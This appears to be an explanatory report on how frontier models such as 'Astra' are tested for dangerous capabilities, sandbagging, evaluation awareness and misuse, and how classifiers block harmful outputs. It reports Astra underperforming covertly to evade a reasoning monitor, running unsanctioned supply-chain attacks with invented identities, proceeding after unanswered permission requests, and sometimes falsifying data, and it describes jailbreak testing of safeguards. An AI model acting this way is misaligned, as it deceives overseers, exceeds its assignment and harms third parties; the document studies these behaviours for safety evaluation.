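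Sandbox Bench is an internal test with 22 targets, modelled on software OpenAI uses in its own systems. The software's makers knew of only one of the flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT‑5.6 Sol on 1.

| Type of software | Targets | Astra | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that run code | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Programs that read file formats | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Programs that control outgoing traffic | 3 | 1 | 0 |

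The test had so few targets that Astra's 45.5% success rate is approximate, but luck would rarely produce a gap as wide as 10 to 1. The test does not show that Astra could break out of OpenAI's systems, because the company has other barriers around this software.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real products, a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

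These trials avoid several problems with benchmarks. They had no answer key to leak, and Astra had to do the whole job, from finding a flaw to using it. But they are expensive, and two successes are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed against other targets.

Astra scored below the indicative threshold for High in OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement. It solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

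### Saturated tests and flawed tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI has retired the two cybersecurity tests it used for the High threshold because they were saturated. The replacements may soon be saturated too. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, was new in Astra's system card, and its makers built it from private programs to prevent contamination. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each.

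When a test saturates, the developer needs a harder one, or it has to assume the ability is there and rely on safeguards.

Answers can also leak through the test itself. In one protein test, which OpenAI is now retiring, the model saw five candidate molecules without being told that exactly one worked. Some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test environment that had "single_true" in its name. Astra's final score was 0.0%, although picking one candidate at random would be right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI does not explain the zero, which may have more to do with how Astra answered than with what it knows about proteins.

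Another test being retired scored DNA designs with a prediction program instead of laboratory measurements. A model could have done well by copying the program's mistakes. Three of OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical threshold use unpublished laboratory results, which makes both leaks and copied mistakes less likely.

### Deliberate underperformance

Better tools and cleaner tests help only if the model isn't sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag without being noticed by telling it to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge while a monitor searched its chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

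When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT‑5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Astra did all this because it was instructed to. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring Astra's reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The experiment is therefore evidence that Astra is able to do these things, but not that it is inclined to. It still weakens any safety argument that depends on a low score, because the developer has to show separately that the model was trying.

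Researchers have looked for signs of sandbagging in the answers themselves. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect patients who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right has almost certainly recognised correct answers and avoided them. The method worked poorly on small language models, because those told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model trying to stay just under a threshold also has no reason to score below chance, so the method would have missed Astra, whose score of 68.9% was far above chance.

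*Propensities Please* (2026) checks whether a model deliberately underperforms on dangerous-capability tests. The model answers harmless questions, then gets the ones it answered correctly a second time, now labelled as a dangerous-capability test. If its score drops, it is probably holding back. The method depends on the model not suspecting such a test when the questions are unlabelled. Real questions about pathogens may make the purpose obvious even without a label, and the model could then underperform both times.

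A third approach is to recover the hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews work with "password-locked" models, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know what these models can do, so they can check whether a technique, such as further training, restores the ability. The paper also notes that detectors that read a model's internal activity work unevenly across models and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Success with password-locked models is encouraging, but a habit that researchers planted may be easier to undo than one a model developed in training.

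### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the output or score it. They first worked out which questions each model answered best, to avoid underestimating its ability.

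The main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, and Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier measurements. Models from every family rated real conversations with Claude models as more natural than real conversations with other models, so the choice of transcripts can change which model appears most aware of being tested. Li and colleagues treat their own scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never think about it unprompted. They also assume that models answer honestly, but a model inclined to sandbag might hide its ability to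 spot tests.

Developers can check a model's chain of thought for unprompted signs that it is aware it may be in a test. OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The true rates may be higher, since a model's awareness may not appear in its written reasoning.

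Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning and found that this changed how often the models acted covertly. A similar experiment by Knecht and colleagues (2026) on openly available reasoning models found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Nayan and colleagues (2026) that may explain the conflict. They found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can have one without the other.

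*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Models' awareness of being tested is probably a less serious problem for capability tests. A multiple-choice biology quiz is obviously a test, but knowing this doesn't distort a model's score unless the model also has a reason to do badly. In a test of whether a model will misbehave, recognising the test may be enough to make it behave well.

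OpenAI tried two remedies for test awareness in its simulation. First, it used real tasks to make the simulation realistic. When GPT‑5.6 Sol had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Second, OpenAI set aside every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra had about 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than GPT‑5.6 Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer across those that remained. Test awareness that the models mentioned therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though awareness they didn't mention still could.

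### What a clean result is worth

Suppose Heron goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a failure rate of 1% is still compatible with the evidence. The developer needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%.

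A safeguard's 1% failure rate matters if people can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 300 has a 95% chance.

OpenAI's simulation is large enough to give a much tighter bound. None of Astra's 54,218 tasks received the highest severity flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0055%, or 1 in 18,000, which would still mean about 55 such cases in a million similar tasks.

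Even this figure is too optimistic if its assumptions fail. The tasks all came from one company's staff, so they resemble one another and provide less evidence than 54,218 independent trials would. The monitor that assigned the flags may also have missed some cases. If it catches only a fraction *r* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*nr*), so missing half the cases doubles the bound.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems, with a forbidden shortcut through nearby systems, and Astra never tried to take it. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted systems and is limited evidence about other situations. In simulated hacking tasks with a different set-up, however, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment.

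## Testing by independent organisations

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested whether Astra would stay within its assignment, and only OpenAI's result was reassuring. Both results can be right, because the two organisations set up different test situations. If OpenAI had relied on its own test alone, it would have missed the problem AISI found.

Outside testers may know things that a developer doesn't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the institute built its hardest hacking tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps defend British networks. A government tester can draw on classified knowledge of real attacks, which a company would struggle to get through hiring. Outsiders also have less to gain from a release, which matters most when someone has to interpret an ambiguous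 result.

### Who the testers are and what power they have

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on them for access. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. A tester that works by voluntary agreement can warn a developer and may be able to warn the public, but it cannot forbid a release. In Astra's case, OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for launch.

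The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

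The other main testers are private organisations. METR, the non-profit whose template policy appears in earlier sections, examines developers' safety claims as well as their models. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems. SecureBio, a non-profit, studies catastrophic biological risks. Irregular, a security company that has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, tests models' hacking ability.

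### The terms of a test

Four of these organisations tested Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, under quite different conditions.

| Tester | What it tested | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking, including attacks on real software and devices | Isolated systems without public internet access |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, computer-based biology tasks and safeguards | Ordinary and helpful-only versions, plus two versions with safeguards |
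| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | A near-final version for three days, with its reasoning visible for two |
| AISI | Attacks outside the assignment, sabotage of safety research, and abilities that could help a model evade monitoring | Access to raw reasoning, but limited time for the monitoring tests |

The version that testers receive matters because a developer may go on training the model after they have finished. Testing a near-final version reduces this problem. Testers can use a helpful-only version to test for dangerous abilities and a version with safeguards to find out what an ordinary user could obtain. SecureBio was studying both questions, so it needed both versions.

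A model's reasoning can help testers interpret what it does. Apollo used Astra's reasoning to count how often the model mentioned being tested. It had no access to GPT‑5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT‑5.5. AISI had planned to use summaries of models' reasoning to monitor them during its own hacking tests, but OpenAI's user interface often failed to supply these summaries for Astra, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

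Testers also benefit from seeing which safeguard stopped them. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. They could then tell which layer to work on next, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that a request failed.

The remaining terms are payment, deadlines and publication rights. A tester paid by a developer has a reason to please it, though a tester with several customers depends less on any one of them. Short deadlines favour existing tests over ones designed for the new model. Publication rights determine whether outsiders can read a tester's own account or must rely on the developer's summary. AISI and Irregular both published their own accounts of testing Astra. Irregular left out technical details of the flaws Astra found because some systems may still have those flaws, which is a good reason for secrecy and unrelated to protecting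 OpenAI.

### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular designed its main test, FrontierCyber, to combine the realism of attacking real products with the repeatability of a benchmark. Each challenge has three fixed parts, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*. The environment is the real system under attack, such as a phone, a database or a browser. The objective is a result such as reading a protected file. The configuration sets where the model starts, which tools and information it has, and how much time or text it may use.

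Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. To prove success, the model must retrieve a hidden value that it could reach only by achieving the objective. Irregular also records partial progress. On one phone, for example, Irregular installed an app with a unique name that the browser had no legitimate way to discover. If the name appeared in the model's reasoning, the model had probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never completed the attack.

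Real systems change, so a challenge may become easier when someone publishes a flaw or harder when the maker fixes one. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, compared with 34, or 15%, for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
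| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The overall gain is large, but the difficulty labels are rough. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three groups. Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, using factors such as how closely experts have already examined the software and how many steps an attack is likely to need. It recommends judging a model across the whole set of challenges because any single prediction may be wrong.

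Astra found several previously unreported flaws. One let it run code on the server of a widely used open-source database. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app that only had permission to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular concluded that someone using Astra for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

Irregular's other tests suggest that Astra is much better than Sol at breaking into systems but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. In ten long simulated operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. On short tests of evasion (getting past defences without detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

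### How Irregular and OpenAI reached different results

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. Four differences could explain how both findings are true.

The two organisations allowed different amounts of effort. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, with up to 64 helper agents. FrontierCyber sets a budget for each challenge to compare models on equal terms. An earlier study by AISI and Irregular found that measured success depends on how much computing a test allows. In that study, most of Irregular's runs cost no more than about $20 on average, though some hard challenges approached $100. Such a budget is reasonable for comparing models, but it may stop a model before it finishes an attack that a determined criminal would pay for.

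OpenAI gave Astra the target's source code and access to the web, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

The targets differed too. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, the barrier that normally confines such code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. In OpenAI's trial, Astra built a chain of attacks that also got out of the sandbox. Neither organisation has named its browser, so outsiders can't tell how closely the targets matched.

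Finally, the sample of seven Elite challenges is small. If Astra could solve a third of all challenges that hard, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Its seven failures give a 95% upper bound of about 35% on its success rate.

OpenAI's trial is better evidence of what Astra can do with plenty of time, because one verified success is enough to show that an attack is possible. Irregular's tests are better evidence of how much Astra improved and how often it succeeds within a fixed budget. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, which neither set of tests measured directly. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are a reason to doubt that it routinely breaks into such systems, but they don't undermine OpenAI's decision to be cautious.

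### A whole network with nobody watching

AISI published another result on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. It had tested Astra on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy represents a company network whose security design had passed a review, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Astra and its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, but GPT‑5.6 Sol never did.

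Progress was fast. Only in April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, which is still very high for an attack that needs no human help.

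However, the test conditions favoured the model. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is especially important given Irregular's finding on evasion. A model that breaks in easily but hides poorly might do much worse against defenders who could notice it and shut it out. AISI would need to repeat the test on the same network with defenders present to find out.

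### SecureBio's results in biology

SecureBio's work provides a rare check on one of OpenAI's scores. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI scored Astra at 55.78%, or 63.11% when adjusted for refusals. The difference implies that Astra refused or only partly answered about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out gives 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or about 60%. SecureBio, scoring the same way, measured 57.8% on a pre-release version.

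The close agreement between the two scores suggests that OpenAI ran and scored the test fairly. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is, because any flaw in the questions would affect both scores.

Astra's 57.8% was the highest score SecureBio had seen on this test, but its knowledge had not improved in every area. It scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 66.5% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, and 61.6% on another biology test, compared with Sol's 67.6%.

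Astra showed clearer gains on tasks that required it to work on a computer. SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, then compared the rebuilt tools' performance with that of the originals. The helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. Both versions of Astra also designed plausible new proteins within the test's limits on time and computing, which no earlier model SecureBio tested had done.

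OpenAI's four tests for its High threshold consist of questions and answers, so they could miss progress in a model that has little more knowledge than its predecessor but saves an expert weeks of programming. Such progress would matter more for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns experts, than for help to novices.

SecureBio also tested whether models could find ways round biosecurity screening. The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol scored almost the same, at 0.728 and 0.726. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both of its criteria, though its experts had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability. Models with nearly the same average score can therefore differ in their best answers, and an attacker might need only one good answer.

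### Attacks outside the assignment

AISI designed its test of unauthorised attacks in response to real incidents in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks on open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. To see whether Astra would keep to its assigned target, AISI simulated a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

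In the tests reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated every system Astra contacted, so its actions could not harm anyone. AISI also turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what Astra would attempt rather than what a customer's copy could carry out.

Astra sometimes wrote malicious code and offered it to a simulated open-source project. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers and first made useful contributions to gain their trust. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI saw such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

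The rate is uncertain. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher figure from the institute's later report. The two figures may cover different sets of simulations or count different actions. By either estimate, the behaviour was common under vague instructions.

The fall from 60 cases to 2 suggests that much of the problem lay in how Astra interpreted its permission, which is partly encouraging because clear instructions are easy to give. But in a subset of runs that AISI examined, Astra always considered the limits of its assignment and still often exceeded them. It frequently asked the user for permission, then sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that no person had replied.

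A serious objection to this evidence is that Astra may have attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only in those cases, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI accepted this objection and was still running experiments on the question when OpenAI released the model. It also pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before attacking real targets. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation may therefore cause real harm by mistake.

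AISI found that Astra attacked more often than GPT‑5.6 Sol or GPT‑5.5. On release day, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than Sol, relying mainly on its own tests. Both statements could be true, since a model may improve in most situations and get worse in one. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work did not include the comparison with earlier models. AISI published that comparison 25 days after the release and may not have completed it by release day.

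Other outside results were better for Astra. AISI never saw it sabotage AI safety research unprompted. Apollo gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether they falsified the data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. However, when asked follow-up questions after the original runs, it sometimes repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

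Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence of good alignment. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI had found such remarks in only 9.6% of simulations based on its staff's real tasks. The reasoning settings may explain part of the gap, but basing simulations on real tasks probably also reduces such remarks. Outside testers seldom have the private company records needed to build these simulations.

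AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. It tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Astra solved problems that would take a person about 31 minutes half the time, while Sol achieved the same success rate on problems that would take about 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not have time to test whether an agent could use these abilities to evade a monitor in practice.

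### How independent the testers are

Developers still control much of the process. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it promised tests by government agencies and "select AI safety organizations". OpenAI chose the private testers, set the terms of their access and decided when to release the model. Apollo had three days for its tests. OpenAI released Astra before AISI had finished its tests of monitoring and its follow-up on simulations.

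The testers were nevertheless willing to publish unwelcome findings. AISI reported that Astra was worse than older models in one important respect, Apollo refused to endorse its own reassuring numbers, and Irregular warned of meaningful risk. On this evidence, the testers' limited time and access are a bigger problem than any lack of honesty. There could still be a selection effect, because a developer may avoid an organisation it expects to be difficult, and the public would not know.

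Developers have good reasons to keep control over outside testing. Details of a pathogen test or an unpatched flaw could help an attacker, and a helpful-only model would be valuable to steal. Outside testing can also cause accidents. OpenAI reports that a mistake in Irregular's set-up gave models access to the public internet during tests that should have been isolated. AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests. OpenAI responded by promising to recommend security controls for outside testers who run risky evaluations.

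Speed is a weaker reason to limit outside testing. A delay costs the developer money and may help its competitors, but the developer sets the timetable and can give testers access earlier. If testers find a problem that needs another week of work, a fixed launch date is a poor reason not to investigate it.

Some remedies improve security without reducing independence. AISI used simulated systems to study attacks without connecting Astra to a real network, and has since strengthened the environment in which it tests dangerous abilities. Simulations are easier for a model to recognise, though, so they can't replace every test on real systems.

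Access is easier to improve. A developer could give testers the information about elicitation listed in METR's template, promise them a minimum period to test the near-final model, and publish the terms of access. It could also let them release their findings on launch day, leaving out details that would help attackers. These steps would let readers tell whether a model had passed a thorough test or testers had lacked the time to test it properly.

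Payment and selection are harder to fix by voluntary agreement. Public funding solves the payment problem for AISI, but the institute still needs a company's permission to test a closed model before release. It has more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can run once the weights are published. AISI has tested two of these, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, and found that their hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For closed models, an independent body could choose the testers and pay them from a common fund. Developers would no longer be able to choose a lenient tester, but the body would need enough technical knowledge to choose well and the authority to insist on access.

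## Detecting and blocking dangerous outputs automatically

Tests show a developer what a model could do if misused. Once customers are using the model, the developer has to keep it from giving dangerous help to a very small number of them without hindering the rest. Staff can't read every conversation, so software makes nearly all the decisions about what to block.

### One request to Astra

Either a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon might ask Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI calls help with such questions dual-use and restricts the riskier kinds for ordinary users.

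OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, where 1 is a perfect safety score, Astra scored 0.998 on the most severe biology requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 0.943 and 0.911 on the same requests. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, it can also switch Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses more dual-use requests.

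In higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses activation classifiers to monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes an answer. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the reply or lets it continue. Internal activity differs between models, so OpenAI has to train separate classifiers for each one.

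Every conversation also goes through a two-step check. First, a fast topic classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It would flag the failed virus experiment, and probably a student's biology homework too. Flagged content then goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a model trained to classify which of OpenAI's threat categories a reply belongs to, if any. It blocks replies in the high-risk categories.

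Some attacks can't be detected from a single reply. OpenAI notes that a user can combine steps that are each permissible, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation. In biology, it worries less about one bad reply getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, and each further request gives the company another chance to notice.

OpenAI tracks accounts as well as replies. An account that reaches a set level of risk gets a more thorough automated review, and sometimes a person reviews it too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or hacking help, or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

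A researcher with a good reason to ask about the virus can seek wider access. OpenAI runs one programme for life-science organisations and another, also called Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. Members can get help with some dual-use work, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Vetted accounts are valuable to steal, so individuals must turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue, the programme's access level for defenders.

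### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how well its filters work and their drawbacks. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of these filters, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

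According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. However, the company's announcement at the time, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that people spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. The more practical version did about as well as the prototype, but that result came from synthetic tests.

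*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. The old classifiers judged the two sides of a conversation separately, and attackers exploited this because a reply can look harmless without the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply in context. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

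To save computing power, Anthropic uses a lightweight filter that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier. If the filter flags a harmless exchange, Anthropic wastes a little computing and the customer notices nothing, so engineers can set it to flag even mildly suspicious exchanges.

In the final design, the cheap filter is a linear probe, a simple kind of activation classifier. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the probe calculates

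*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at that token. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens before this conversion, so that one odd word would not cause a whole reply to be flagged as harmful.

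The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed *a* to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion calculations, about 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

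The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
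| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%, so a developer can hardly argue that such protection requires too much.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but at that same rate they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers' questions and payments also changed between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

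Anthropic reports an 87% drop in false refusals, from 0.38% with the first version to 0.05% with the final design. The drop is about a third when measured from the older design in the table, which Anthropic had already improved and which had a rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the previous design either, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts broke that design with substantial effort and automated tools. A more skilled group may therefore succeed where one group of testers has failed.

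### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when it screens for something very rare. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 1,000 out of 1 billion conversations are dangerous. A first filter that uses little compute has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A stronger filter then checks the conversations the first one flags, with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

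| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cheap filter | 950 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| After the stronger filter | about 900 | about 5,000 | about 15% |

The first filter, which uses little compute, flags 95% of the 1,000 dangerous conversations (950) and 0.1% of the nearly one billion harmless ones (about a million). The stronger filter then keeps 95% of the dangerous conversations flagged (about 900) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (about 5,000). Roughly one in seven of the remaining flags is therefore correct. The second filter also raises the number of dangerous conversations missed from 50 to about 100.

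The stronger filter checks only about one conversation in a thousand, so the developer can use a large, slow model for it. This is the reasoning behind both OpenAI's safety reasoner and Anthropic's second classifier.

The example probably overstates the stronger filter's accuracy. The harmless conversations that reach it are the ones most similar to dangerous conversations, so it may wrongly flag far more than 0.5% of them. At 5%, it would wrongly flag 50,000, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

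A developer can tolerate this when a flag only blocks a reply, because the user can rephrase the question or move on. But a single flag would be a very poor basis for banning someone. Repeated flags look like better evidence. In the example, both filters wrongly flag a harmless conversation about five times in a million. If these mistakes were random, someone with 1,000 harmless conversations would have only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of two or more false flags.

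The same legitimate users, such as virologists and security testers, will set off the filters by mistake week after week. Repeated flags therefore show that someone works on a sensitive subject, but they are much weaker evidence of bad intentions. OpenAI calls action against accounts a "coarse tool" for this reason. It can also invite a flagged user to apply for vetted access, which makes sense because that user may be the kind of person the programme is for.

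### Why the layers do not simply multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A developer who quotes such a figure is assuming independence.

Now suppose one attack in twenty defeats every layer. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. The chance of getting past all three becomes

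0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

This is about 5%, or fifty times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the attacks that defeat every layer. Halving the number of those attacks would cut the total by about half, while halving each layer's other misses would barely change it.

Real attackers make the problem worse because, once they find an attack that works, they use it again and tell others.

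In biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers and its later searches for abuse. OpenAI says this is meant to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that they are less likely to fail together. Separate training is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards still fail together.

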